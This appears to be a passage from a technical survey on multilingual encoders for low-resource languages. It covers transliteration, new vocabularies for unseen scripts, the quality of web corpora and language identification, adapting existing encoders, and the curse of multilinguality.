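| Uyghur names | 24.3 → 35.7 | 34.7 → 55.2 | 53.8 |
| Sorani names | 70.5 → 77.8 | 75.6 → 82.7 | 80.5 |
| Meadow Mari names | 55.2 → 58.2 | 57.6 → 65.9 | 56.1 |
| Erzya parsing (LAS) | 61.2 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 65.5 | 65.1 |
| Buryat parsing (LAS) | 50.3 → 45.8 | 52.9 → 51.9 | – |
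| Mingrelian names | 53.6 → 41.8 | 68.4 → 62.6 | 48.2 |

Transliteration raised Uyghur scores by 18 points in parsing and 20 in finding names, and Sorani scores by 7. The transliterated Uyghur model still performed only about as well as the older system, slightly worse in parsing and slightly better at finding names. Its tagging accuracy rose to 89.8, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives the score before transliteration as 88.4 in one place and 77.3 in another.

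In one control, BERT models trained from scratch on a single language did not benefit from transliteration, and the Uyghur model lost 2.7 points in parsing. Latin spelling therefore does not make Uyghur easier in itself, so mBERT's gains must come from what it had already learnt from other text in Latin letters. In a second control, transliteration into Latin letters lowered every score for Arabic, Russian and Japanese, which mBERT had seen in their own scripts. Arabic lost 4.1 points in parsing and 6.9 on names.

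Transliteration lowered performance on Mingrelian for a similar reason. mBERT was pretrained on its relative Georgian in Georgian script, which Mingrelian no longer shared after transliteration. The same may be true of Buryat, since mBERT was pretrained on its relative Mongolian in Cyrillic.

### Script, relatedness or amount of text

Maltese is a Semitic language written in the Latin script, but the Semitic languages in mBERT's pretraining text, Arabic and Hebrew, use other scripts. Uyghur has close relatives in the pretraining text, but they use different scripts from Uyghur, Latin for Turkish and Cyrillic for Kazakh. In parsing, mBERT trailed the older system by 5.3 points in Maltese and 22.4 in Uyghur.

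The amount of text does not explain this difference. Muller and colleagues had 105,000 unlabelled sentences in Uyghur and 50,000 in Maltese, but adaptation raised the parsing score by only 3.4 points for Uyghur, compared with 7.7 for Maltese. Sindhi and Sorani had more than 370,000 sentences each and were still classed as hard, while Wolof, with 10,000 sentences in Latin script, was classed as intermediate.

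Uyghur benefited little from related languages in a different script until transliteration let it share their spelling. Maltese had a shared script but no close relative, and it did worse than the older system, though a modest amount of text was enough to close the gap. The comparison is imperfect because Maltese has many words from Italian and English, which fill much of the Latin part of the vocabulary. Its script therefore helped it more than it would have helped another Semitic language.

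Muller and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on Finnish and Estonian and tested it zero-shot on two smaller Uralic languages. Its labeled attachment score was 40.3 in Livvi, which uses Latin letters, and 18.6 in Erzya, which uses Cyrillic. They attributed the difference to script, but Livvi is also much closer to Finnish than Erzya is, so the result is weaker evidence for a script effect than it first appears. Transliterating Erzya into Latin letters did not improve its supervised scores, although the conversion program followed Russian conventions and was not designed to resemble Finnish spelling.

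Muller and colleagues concluded that transfer across scripts works only if the model was trained on related languages in the same script. This may be consistent with the artificial-language experiments, in which a new script alone did almost no harm, because those models had a vocabulary that covered the new script and plenty of pretraining text in it, and an unseen language has neither.

### A new vocabulary for a new script

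Transliteration needs rules for each language, and many languages have none. Pfeiffer and colleagues kept the script and replaced the vocabulary instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Build a vocabulary of 10,000 pieces from the Wikipedia edition in the new language.
2. Give each piece a new vector. At 768 numbers per vector, this takes 7.68 million new weights.
3. Train the new vectors on the same Wikipedia text by hiding words, along with small extra layers called adapters. The rest of mBERT stays frozen.
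4. Fine-tune a separate adapter for the task on a well-resourced language. At test time, swap in the new language's vectors and adapter.

One version starts the new vectors from random numbers. Another copies mBERT's vector for any piece that is also in mBERT's vocabulary. Even Amharic shares 13% of its pieces with mBERT, mostly single characters, numerals and words in Latin letters.

A third version reduces the amount to learn. It approximates mBERT's table of vectors, X, as the product of two smaller tables:

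X ≈ F × G

F has 100 numbers for each piece, and G converts those 100 numbers into a full vector of 768. G describes patterns that hold across mBERT's languages, so a new language can start from it. The new language needs only its own F, which has 10,000 × 100, or 1 million, weights. A variation sorts the pieces into ten groups and gives each group its own G.

The table shows F1 on names in zero-shot transfer, averaged over English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic as source languages.

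| Target languages | mBERT | Adapters, old vocabulary | New vocabulary, random start | New vocabulary, copied vectors | Ten groups, copied vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 that mBERT had seen | 55.3 | 60.6 | 59.1 | 64.5 | 62.3 |
| 9 unseen, script covered | 35.1 | 52.2 | 39.0 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 5 unseen, script not covered | 6.6 | 18.9 | 48.1 | 52.5 | 50.5 |

For the five uncovered scripts, a new vocabulary raised the score from 18.9 to about 50, while adapters with the old vocabulary gained only 12 points over plain mBERT. For unseen languages in a covered script, adapters gave nearly all the improvement, and the new vocabulary made little difference on average. The new vocabulary did help Sindhi, whose score rose from 37.1 to 46.4, as expected from its high share of unknown tokens.

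Scores on names probably overstate how well the new models handle these languages. The longest pieces that Sinhala shares with mBERT include "Bangladesh", "Australia" and "Zimbabwe" in Latin letters, and a model can recognise such a name without understanding the sentence around it. Parsing is a stricter test, and the parsing results in Amharic were poor. The table gives UAS and LAS for four source languages. The last two columns give the best score among eight versions of the new vocabulary, chosen on the test data, so they are slightly inflated.

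| Source language | mBERT (UAS / LAS) | Adapters, old vocabulary (UAS / LAS) | Best UAS, new vocabulary | Best LAS, new vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.5 / 12.6 | 11.7 / 9.6 | 35.1 | 16.1 |
| Chinese | 7.7 / 0.6 | 12.6 / 9.8 | 37.6 | 15.4 |
| Japanese | 10.0 / 0.9 | 12.3 / 9.7 | 40.9 | 16.5 |
| Arabic | 7.3 / 1.1 | 19.4 / 1.5 | 35.4 | 8.9 |

With transfer from Arabic, the unlabeled attachment score (UAS) rose from 7.3 to 35.4, but the labeled attachment score (LAS) never passed 8.9. The version that reached 8.9 had a UAS of 34.0, so about two words in three still had the wrong head, and only one in eleven had both the right head and the right relation. A new vocabulary gives the model usable input in Amharic, but the result is far from a working parser.

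Arabic is the only one of the four source languages related to Amharic, but it gave the worst labels, and Japanese gave the best. Amharic and Japanese both put the verb at the end of the sentence and Arabic does not, so word order may have mattered more than ancestry. The evidence comes from one small set of experiments on one language, but it is a reason not to choose a source language by family alone.

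### Why romanisation helps, and when it stops helping

Transliteration into Latin letters, or romanisation, gives every language the same characters, creates shared word pieces, and makes words that sound alike look alike. In *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by pretraining 16 small encoders, one for each combination of four sets of eight languages and four ways of writing text: the original spelling, romanised text, a phonetic alphabet and a cipher.

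The cipher moves each letter of the romanised text a fixed number of places along the alphabet, with a different number for each language. If English letters move four places, "apple" becomes "ettpi". All languages then use the same letters, but related words no longer look alike. Jung and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labels in each test language. The table shows their results for unseen languages, averaged over the four language sets.

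| Way of writing | Names (F1) | Tagging | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original spelling | 67.5 | 79.1 | 57.6 |
| Cipher | 71.6 | 88.5 | 60.9 |
| Phonetic alphabet | 71.5 | 88.1 | 61.0 |
| Romanised | 73.8 | 89.3 | 62.3 |

Across all languages, romanised text did best in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and language set. Yet the cipher alone gave about two thirds of the gain on names, nearly three quarters on entailment and over nine tenths on tagging. Most of the benefit therefore came from using characters the model had seen before, and a smaller part from recognisable words. The result for Uyghur may have a similar explanation, since Uyghur, like Sindhi, has letters that Arabic lacks. The gains in this experiment are probably larger than a real encoder would show, because two of the four language sets contained only Latin-script languages, and a model trained on those has no useful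 pieces for any other script.

Two recent studies suggest that developers need not worry much about the exact conversion scheme. In *Universal or Language-Family-Specific Script Unification for Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Zhang (2026) converted 11 Turkic languages into Latin letters in two ways, with a general-purpose program and with a 34-letter alphabet designed for the Turkic family. The program turns both Turkish "ı" and "i" into "i", while the Turkic alphabet keeps them apart. With fastText, an older kind of static word vector built from strings of letters, the two schemes averaged 82.5 and 82.4 on names. Separate fastText systems for each language in its own script averaged 67.6, but they also lacked the labels from the other languages, so the script accounts for only part of that difference. In Uyghur the separate system averaged 48.1 over three runs, against 65.5 with the Turkic alphabet,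 but one of the three runs collapsed to 20.1. The other two scored 60.3 and 64.0.

*One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (Ebing, Keller and Glavaš, 2026) tested whether romanisation harms languages with plenty of text. The study pretrained encoders on the same documents in native and romanised form for Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Vietnamese. Over five tasks, the native-script models averaged 79.7 and the romanised ones 78.4 or 79.2, depending on the romanisation program. Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese lost almost nothing, even though one program removed the marks that show tone in Vietnamese. Chinese lost 4.3 points with the simpler program and 2.1 with one that keeps more distinctions, and Japanese lost 3.2 and 1.3. A single romanised model for all six languages did about as well as its native-script counterpart. The experiment shows that romanisation would do little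 harm to these languages, but it did not test whether low-resource languages would gain.

The benefit also depends on which script the model has seen. *TUMLU* (2025), a set of exam-style questions in Turkic languages, includes Uyghur in both Arabic and Latin letters. It reports that Llama 3.1 70B averaged 28.5% in Arabic script and 41.3% in Latin. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70.8% in Arabic script and 64.5% in Latin, and Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B also did better in Arabic script. Almost all Uyghur text uses the Arabic script, so a model that has learnt from enough of it is likely to do worse in Latin. All four models are now old, but the pattern matches the losses Muller and colleagues found for Arabic and Russian.

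### Fairer vocabularies, and models without one

A vocabulary can also be unfair to a script that it covers. The usual algorithm, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in the whole training corpus, so most merges go to the languages with the most text. Text in other languages is split into more pieces for the same content, and their speakers pay more for services that charge by the piece. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) changes the merge rule to progressively even out how much each language's text shrinks. On 12 multilingual benchmarks, models with the new vocabulary matched those with ordinary BPE, with no systematic loss and no general improvement in scores.

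A larger vocabulary does not guarantee that text is split more fairly across languages. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) tested parity-aware vocabularies of 45,000 to 135,000 pieces on English and several Southeast Asian languages. The larger vocabularies shortened English text most, and the gap in length between English and the other languages grew by 36%. The algorithm limits only how badly the worst-off language does, so English can still gain more merges as the vocabulary grows.

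Some researchers drop the vocabulary altogether and build models that process bytes, the units in which computers store text. These models can represent any character. But the standard encoding uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for an Arabic or Cyrillic letter and three for an Amharic character. The Amharic word for "church" has 8 characters and takes 24 bytes, while the English word takes 6. *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (2026) cites earlier findings that the same content differs in length across languages, whether measured in bytes, characters or word pieces.

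Pixel models avoid both problems by drawing text as an image and processing patches of the image instead of word pieces. In *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025), a pixel model beat single-language BERT models in languages whose scripts were new to both, by 3.1 points in Bengali, 1.6 in Telugu and 0.7 in Tamil. BERT did better on the same task in scripts that both were trained on, probably because word pieces give it a fixed place to store what a word means, which image patches don't provide.

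A compromise is to add pixel input to an existing model. In *Overcoming Vocabulary Constraints with Pixel-level Fallback*, Lotz, Setiawan and colleagues (2025) took models trained mainly on English and added a small network that turns pictures of text into vectors. This improved machine translation and transfer between languages, and it outperformed both byte input and the usual method of adding new pieces to the vocabulary.

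### What transliteration costs, and who bears it

Transliteration can erase differences that readers rely on. In Chinese, the words for "mother" and "horse" differ in tone and character, but both become "ma" in plain Latin letters. Ebing and colleagues found that transliteration hurt performance more on tasks that label each word than on tasks that label a whole sentence, where the surrounding text can usually make the meaning clear.

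Combining the original and the converted text does not always help. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026), a survey of transliteration research, describes cases in which a model trained on both forms did worse because the two forms interfered with each other. It also describes experiments in which adding transliterated text made the model's representations of correct translations more similar, but had the same effect on random sentence pairs.

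Whether speakers have to give up their script depends on the product. In classification or search, they can keep typing in it, because the software converts the text internally and returns a label or a page. A chatbot or translator has to produce text, which users generally expect in their own script. Converting Latin letters back into that script introduces errors when two of its letters were converted to the same Latin letter. Jayakumar and colleagues point to a reversible scheme, from *Enhancing Cross-Lingual Transfer through Reversible Transliteration* (2025), that guarantees exact recovery of the original text and gave better translations into low-resource languages than adapting the vocabulary.

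Some speakers already use Latin letters by choice. Narabizi, the North African Arabic of text messages and online comments, is one of the 15 languages in Muller and colleagues' study, and bilingual users elsewhere often romanise their languages when they type. A model that handles only the official script would serve these speakers worse than one that handles Latin letters. Muller and colleagues measured accuracy but did not ask Uyghur or Sorani speakers what they prefer, and a higher parsing score does not show that speakers would accept a Latin-only product.

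Always converting text to Latin letters also carries a longer-term risk, because it gives developers less reason to build vocabularies for other scripts. *TransliCo* (2024) makes the related objection that transliteration bypasses the script barrier without removing it. It proposes training a model on sentences paired with their Latin transliterations and making their representations more similar, so that the model can keep working on the original script. *Breaking the Script Barrier in Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) applies similar training to an existing encoder and reports consistent gains in zero-shot transfer for two groups of neighbouring languages that use different scripts. Jayakumar and colleagues caution that closer alignment between scripts has not always led to better transfer.

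Research on Maltese offers another way to keep a low-resource language's spelling intact. Earlier work rewrote Maltese in Arabic letters so that an Arabic model could process it, which helped in some situations. *Cross-Lingual Transfer from Related Languages* (2024) rewrites only the words of Arabic origin, because rewriting everything ignores the Italian and English parts of the language. *Data Augmentation for Maltese NLP using Transliterated and Machine Translated Arabic Data* (2025) instead converts Arabic training data into Maltese spelling. The conversion rules cannot produce all of Maltese, since letters such as "p" and "v" rarely occur in its words of Arabic origin. But this method changes only the Arabic text, which is plentiful, so Maltese speakers' own writing reaches the model unchanged.

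## How much text exists, and what adding more achieves

Transliteration and new vocabularies help an encoder make better use of a language's existing text, but they don't add more. The web holds far more text than the Wikipedias Google used for mBERT, but most of it is in languages that already had plenty. Much of the text that corpora label as a small language is not in that language.

### Three corpora compared

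*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 20 terabytes of text extracted from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken between 2013 and April 2024. The corpus leaves out English, which has a companion corpus. The table compares *FineWeb2* with the Wikipedia archives that Wu and Dredze measured and the web corpus that Conneau and colleagues collected for XLM-R.

| Language | Wikipedia archive | XLM-R's web corpus | FineWeb2 |
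|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.5 GB | 300.8 GiB | left out |
| Russian | 2.8–5.7 GB | 278.0 GiB | 5,820 GB |
| Dutch | 0.7–1.4 GB | 29.3 GiB | 398 GB |
| Icelandic | 22–44 MB | 3.2 GiB | 10.3 GB |
| Mongolian | 22–44 MB | 3.0 GiB | 8.5 GB |
| Swahili | 22–44 MB | 1.6 GiB | 3.1 GB |
| Afrikaans | 44–88 MB | 1.3 GiB | 7.7 GB |
| Amharic | not in mBERT | 0.8 GiB | 2.5 GB |
| Yoruba | 10 MB | none | under 2.4 GB |

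The Wikipedia archives are compressed, so the table is more reliable for comparing languages than for comparing corpora. A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.

Moving from Wikipedia to the web greatly increased the text available for some languages. Mongolian went from 6 million tokens to 248 million. On Wu and Dredze's scale, where each step is a doubling, that takes it from 5 to about 10, level with the Arabic, Dutch and Swedish Wikipedias. But mBERT, trained on Wikipedia, covers Yoruba, while XLM-R, trained on web text, does not.

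FineWeb2, a later corpus, mostly added text in big languages. It has about 20 times as much Russian as XLM-R's corpus but less than twice as much Swahili, although it draws on 96 web snapshots rather than 12. The ratio of Russian to Swahili text is about 170 to 1 in XLM-R's corpus and about 1,900 to 1 in FineWeb2. The two teams filtered pages differently, so some of this difference may reflect filtering rather than what is on the web.

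Sizes in bytes also overstate how much text exists in some scripts. XLM-R's corpus has 0.8 GiB each of Amharic and Welsh, but Amharic characters take more bytes, and the Amharic text has 68 million tokens, compared with 141 million for Welsh. But the published token count for Ukrainian, 6.5 million in 84.6 GiB, must be a mistake.

Conneau and colleagues found that a BERT model usually needs at least a few hundred MiB of text to learn a language. Seven of the languages XLM-R officially covers have only about 0.1 GiB each in its training corpus: Assamese, Bosnian, Breton, Oromo, Scottish Gaelic, Sundanese and Xhosa. For these languages, XLM-R has to rely mainly on what it learnt from other languages.

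FineWeb2 has text for 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 474 have more than 1,000 documents and only 203 have at least 10,000. In 70% of the 1,868, more than half of the documents come from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects, and the Bible accounts for most of that. Penedo and colleagues say this is because many languages have little else online, and because the program that identifies languages was often trained on Bible translations, so it may miss other kinds of writing.

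### Text in the wrong language

All these web counts depend on a classifier's guess about the language of each page. XLM-R's corpus has 0.1 GiB of Bosnian and 20.5 GiB of Croatian, whereas FineWeb2 has more Bosnian (49 GB) than Croatian (36 GB). The two languages are so similar that these differences probably reflect how each corpus's classifier labels pages more than how much text exists on the web in each language.

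For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check five public datasets. OSCAR and mC4, which Google used to train mT5, contain running text for pretraining. CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix pair sentences with their translations. The volunteers read up to 100 random lines from each of 205 corpora, each covering one language in one dataset. They marked every line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all, and also marked wrong translations in the sentence pairs.

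The audit found no correct lines in 15 of the 205 corpora, and fewer than half the lines were correct in 87. CCAligned and WikiMatrix account for 63 of those 87. The running text in OSCAR and mC4 was better, but fewer than half the lines were correct in 20 of their 99 corpora.

| Dataset | Correct, every language counted equally | Correct, languages weighted by size | Wrong language | Not language |
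|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 87.2% | 98.7% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| mC4 | 72.4% | 92.7% | 16.0% | 11.4% |

The last two columns count every language equally. The difference between the first two columns explains why developers had not noticed the problem. A line drawn at random from mC4 has a more than 63% chance of being in one of its eight largest languages, where the text is nearly perfect, so anyone who spot-checks the dataset as a whole will conclude that it is clean.

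Much of the text labelled Shona in mC4 is Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian is Twi, a language of Ghana. The classifier had no label for Kinyarwanda or Twi, so it gave their pages the closest label it had. Romanised text was especially bad. In CCAligned, every sampled line of Urdu in its usual script was correct, but only 0.5% of the romanised Urdu was. XLM-R's corpus also includes romanised Urdu, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Kreutzer and colleagues did not audit that corpus, so its quality is an open question.

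These percentages do not describe web text in general, because the volunteers focused on the smallest corpora and on languages that one of them could read. One person judged each line, often without knowing the language. The instructions were lenient, which would make the corpora look better than they are. The audit also did not measure how much text came from translation software, and a machine-translated page can pass as correct. Wikipedia is not a safe alternative, and its problems go beyond the bot-written Cebuano edition. When Penedo and colleagues listed the most common words in each Wikipedia edition, some lists were mostly English because those editions contained so much English text.

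Bad text affects the models trained on it. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared the results of their audit with the scores of a translation model whose training data included CCAligned and WikiMatrix. Translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct lines and 0.66 with the amount of data. Its correlation with the product of the two, an estimate of the number of good sentences, was 0.73. With 21 languages, the difference between 0.66 and 0.73 could be chance, but it is in the expected direction.

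Stricter filtering removes good text along with bad. When Kreutzer and colleagues ran a better classifier over their noisiest corpora, the share of correct text rose from 8% to 80% in Lingala and from 2% to 33% in Oromo, but the classifier also threw out half of the good sentences. About 22,000 sentences shrank to 3,000 in Lingala and 1,000 in Oromo, probably too few to train a model.

### Why a good classifier fails on small languages

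A classifier can be right almost every time and still produce a corpus that is nearly all wrong. Suppose the web has 50 million pages in Persian and 1,000 in Gilaki, a related language of northern Iran. A classifier that mislabels one Persian page in a thousand will add 50,000 Persian pages to the 1,000 real Gilaki ones:

precision = 1,000 / (1,000 + 50,000) ≈ 2%

Penedo and colleagues asked native speakers to label 2,000 random documents in each of three languages. Only 2.1% of the supposed Gilaki documents were in Gilaki.

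They then tried to remove documents in the wrong language. For each language, they listed words that are common in it and rare in other languages, and dropped any document that contained none of them, unless its web address pointed to the language. The last column of the table gives the share of genuine documents that this filter kept.

| Language | Genuine before filtering | Genuine after filtering | Genuine documents kept |
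|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

FineWeb2 lists 844 million words of Moroccan Arabic, more than it lists for Swahili. If the share found in an audit holds for the whole corpus, only about 35 million of those words are Moroccan Arabic. Penedo and colleagues attribute the mislabeling to the classifier's training data, which represents the language poorly. Before filtering, about a third of some 1,900 languages had more than 10% of documents without a single word characteristic of the language, though most languages had very few such documents.

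The confidence threshold matters too. A classifier attaches a score between 0 and 1 to each guess, and developers discard pages below some cut-off. Earlier teams used one cut-off for every language. Penedo and colleagues trained a small generative model on each of several versions of the data and found that Arabic and Russian did best with a cut-off above 0.8. Swahili did best at about 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili. They settled on a rule that follows the scores in each language:

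cut-off = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

The median and standard deviation are those of the classifier's confidence scores for the language. A language that the classifier identifies easily has high scores and gets a high cut-off, up to 0.9. A language that it often confuses with a related language gets a lower cut-off, so that less genuine text is lost.

The full procedure produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora did in 11 of the 14 languages tested. But only two of the 14, Swahili and Telugu, have little text, and in some languages a corpus that speakers had cleaned by hand produced better models.

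### From Wikipedia to the web

Conneau and colleagues directly tested what more text achieves. They pretrained BERT-sized models on Wikipedia and then on web text, without changing the design, and compared entailment accuracy. Each model covered either one language or seven.

| Language | One language: Wikipedia → web | Seven languages: Wikipedia → web |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84.5 → 86.7 | 82.3 → 85.7 |
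| French | 78.6 → 81.2 | 76.8 → 78.6 |
| Russian | 75.5 → 78.2 | 72.5 → 76.4 |
| Chinese | 77.7 → 79.5 | 73.1 → 74.8 |
| Urdu | 57.3 → 65.1 | 62.3 → 66.9 |
| Swahili | 60.1 → 70.8 | 60.8 → 71.2 |

When Conneau and colleagues pretrained models on web pages instead of Wikipedia, scores rose by more than 10 points for Swahili and 2 or 3 for English. Pretraining on the Swahili and Urdu Wikipedias alone worked about as well as starting from random weights, so the models learned almost nothing useful from it. This is among the best evidence that a shortage of text causes low scores, because the languages, task and network stayed the same. But web pages also differ from encyclopedia articles in subject and style, so the gain is not due purely to the amount of text.

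It also helps to explain why Wu and Dredze's single-language models, trained on small Wikipedias, did worse than mBERT.

### Adapting an existing encoder

Training a new encoder is expensive, so developers usually adapt an existing one. Developers made AfroXLMR by continuing XLM-R's pretraining on text in 17 African languages, English, French and Arabic, so that one model could serve them all. A later version covers 76 languages. AfroXLMR was the strongest encoder in the parsing tests on African treebanks, but it beat XLM-R by less than three points, a much smaller gain than Ebrahimi and others got in Quechua entailment by adapting XLM-R to Quechua alone.

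Glot500 takes the same approach to 511 languages, most of them low-resource. It generally does better than XLM-R, but it includes only languages for which its developers could find at least 30,000 sentences, and most of the world's languages fall short of that.

The New Testament is available in over 1,600 languages, many of which have little other text. In *How to Adapt Your Pretrained Multilingual Model to 1600 Languages* (2021), Ebrahimi and Kann adapted XLM-R using that text alone. Average gains over XLM-R reached 17.7 points in tagging and 6.3 F1 points in finding names, and continuing the pretraining worked better than more elaborate methods. An English New Testament has fewer than 200,000 words, all on related subjects and in a style that nobody uses for text messages or news. The gains from such a short, narrow text suggest that XLM-R started with very little information about these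 languages.

The most optimistic result comes from the north of the Netherlands. Gronings, a variety of Low Saxon, and West Frisian are close relatives of Dutch. "Tom is a boy" is "Tom is n jong" in Gronings and "Tom is een jongen" in Dutch. To find out how little text would be enough, de Vries, Bartelds and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Monolingual Models*, combined two separately trained halves of a model:

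1. They fine-tuned the upper layers of a Dutch BERT on Dutch part-of-speech tags, keeping its word-piece vectors fixed.
2. Separately, they gave the original Dutch BERT a new vocabulary of 10,000 Gronings pieces and trained only the vectors for those pieces, by hiding words in unlabelled Gronings text.
3. They joined the Gronings vectors to the fine-tuned layers and tagged Gronings sentences.

They did the same with German, English and multilingual models, and varied the amount of Gronings text. The table gives tagging accuracy. The first row shows the original models with their old vocabularies.

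| Gronings text | Dutch BERT | German BERT | English BERT | mBERT, fine-tuned on Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 25.4 | 26.6 | 72.4 |
| 1 MB | 70.2 | 39.8 | 32.2 | 23.8 |
| 5 MB | 89.5 | 83.5 | 50.5 | 70.0 |
| 10 MB | 91.4 | 85.5 | 68.2 | 87.6 |
| 43 MB | 91.7 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 89.3 |

A Dutch model adapted with 10 MB of Gronings text, about 1.9 million tokens, reached 91.4% tagging accuracy, and four times as much text added almost nothing. An older tagger trained on labelled Gronings sentences scored 91.9%. Earlier work had shown good results from this method only with 400 MB or more. The Dutch model also beat mBERT with every amount of text tested, so for a language with a well-documented close relative, a model of that relative may be a better starting point than one covering a hundred languages.

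English BERT never passed 70% accuracy, which shows how much the result depends on starting from a closely related language. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.85 with the linguistic distance between the source and target languages. De Vries and colleagues also used a quarter of the labelled sentences to choose among versions of each model, and many languages don't have enough labelled text to do that. They tested only tagging, where Dutch and Gronings sentences often match word for word, so the same 10 MB of text might help much less with question answering.

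Few low-resource languages have both the text and the well-resourced relative that Gronings has. The whole Yoruba Wikipedia had about half as much text as the Gronings model needed, and Yoruba has no relative with resources close to those of Dutch. Relatives that use another script may not help much, as the small gain from adapting mBERT to Uyghur showed.

### The curse of multilinguality

Even if related languages help each other, training one model on as many languages as possible can lower its scores. Conneau and colleagues pretrained models of the same size on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. Scores improved from 7 to 15 languages, especially in Swahili and Urdu, then dropped with each further increase. Average entailment accuracy over the same seven languages fell from 71.8% in the 7-language model to 67.7% in the 100-language model.

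Conneau and colleagues argue that adding languages eventually hurts a model because it has a fixed number of weights to store everything it learns. The first few languages added teach it patterns that help with other languages, and this benefit outweighs the harm of sharing the weights. Later languages mostly compete for the same weights. Languages also compete for vocabulary entries and training time, so a change that favours small languages tends to worsen results for large ones. Conversely, when Conneau and colleagues sampled well-resourced languages more often, English and French improved while Swahili and Urdu got worse.

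Larger models lose less accuracy as languages are added. Conneau and colleagues widened the vectors from 768 numbers to 960 for the 30-language model, which made it as accurate as the 7-language one. Widening them to 1,152 for 100 languages did not achieve this, and they suspected the cause was the vocabulary, which they had kept at 150,000 entries. In another comparison, increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 entries raised average accuracy by 2.8 points, even though they shrank the rest of the network to compensate.

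A bigger encoder needs a more powerful computer to run. A clinic or newspaper with one modest server might be better off with a small model for a dozen related languages than with a large one for a hundred, though Wu and Dredze's results suggest otherwise for languages with almost no text.

### Adding languages at the end

Marone and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off in mmBERT by bringing in languages gradually over three training stages, hiding fewer words and sampling small languages more heavily at each stage. The sampling power in the table works like α in mBERT and XLM-R, so a lower value gives small languages a bigger share.

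| Stage | Languages | Tokens | Sampling power | Words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | about 2 trillion | 0.7 | 30% |
| 2 | 110 | 600 billion | 0.5 | 15% |
| 3 | 1,833 | 100 billion | 0.3 | 5% |

Tiny corpora mixed into all three trillion tokens would be extremely rare unless the same pages were repeated many times. Marone and colleagues wanted to avoid repeating any page more than about five times. They also expected a model already trained on Icelandic to learn Faroese quickly. For the larger of the two mmBERT models, they ran the last stage three times, once mainly on English, once on the 110 languages and once on all 1,833. They then merged the weights into one model.

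To test whether the model had learned the languages added last, they fine-tuned the versions on English question answering and tested them in Tigrinya and Faroese, which appear only in the last stage. The version with all 1,833 languages beat the one with 110 by 12.1 F1 points in Tigrinya and 15.4 in Faroese. The paper calls the first language "Tigray", but the test set is in Tigrinya, which people speak in Eritrea and the Tigray region of Ethiopia.

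The two gains are similar in points, but the final scores are very different. Marone and colleagues report increases of 68% for Tigrinya and 26% for Faroese, which implies a rise from about 18 to 30 in Tigrinya and from about 59 to 75 in Faroese. A Faroese system that scores 75 might be useful, but a Tigrinya system that scores 30 is not.

Two languages are a small sample of the 1,723 added in the last stage. Marone and colleagues say they chose them because so few low-resource languages have good test data, but the choice also favours languages with close relatives. mmBERT had already been trained on Icelandic before Faroese was added, and on Amharic, which is related to Tigrinya and uses the same script, before Tigrinya was added. A language without a relative or a shared script in the earlier training data might gain much less. The text added in the last stage also came largely from FineWeb2,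 so for many of the 1,723 languages it was mostly Bible translations, and some of it was probably in another language.

The experiment shows that 100 billion tokens at the end of training are enough to teach a model something about a new language. It compares adding these languages late with not adding them at all, rather than with including them from the start, so it cannot show that the schedule is what helped.

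mmBERT does not seem to have paid for its breadth with lower scores in big languages. EuroBERT, a 2025 encoder trained on only 15 languages, averaged 71.9% on entailment in ten of them. The smaller mmBERT averaged 75.8%, with 140 million weights against EuroBERT's 210 million. The larger mmBERT also beat the base XLM-R on entailment after training on 3 trillion tokens, half as many as XLM-R. Marone and colleagues credit better data. These models differ in too many ways to prove that the curse has gone, but the number of languages is clearly not the only thing that decides how well an encoder does.

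### Larger models without more text

When data is scarce, developers may hope that a larger model will make up for it. For pictures and text, de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual*, found that it did not. They compared two sizes of CLIP, a model that matches images with words, using 210 street scenes and 11 nouns such as "bus" and "pedestrian" in 13 languages. For each noun they marked the part of the picture that matched best, and measured how far it overlapped with the part that matched the English word:

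overlap = (area in both) / (area in either)

If the English and Basque words each pick out 10 squares of the picture and share 5 of them, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

The average overlap in nine well-resourced languages was 0.612 with the smaller model and 0.608 with the larger. The average for Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish fell from 0.498 to 0.465, so the gap widened from 0.114 to 0.143. Arabic gained 0.033, while Basque lost 0.056 and Luxembourgish 0.076. De Curtò and colleagues think that a larger model can make better use of the plentiful Arabic in its training data, but that the data contain too little Basque or Luxembourgish for it to do the same.

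That explanation is plausible, though the study did not count the training text in each language. XLM-R's corpus is a rough guide, because both models use an XLM-R text encoder, and it has 28 GiB of Arabic, 2 GiB of Basque and no Luxembourgish. But Italian, which has plenty of text, also lost 0.036, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with scarcity. The image encoder and the text encoder both grew, so the study cannot show which caused the change. Overlap with English also measures agreement, not accuracy, so it would fall if the larger model moved its English answer to a better place and left the Basque one where it was.

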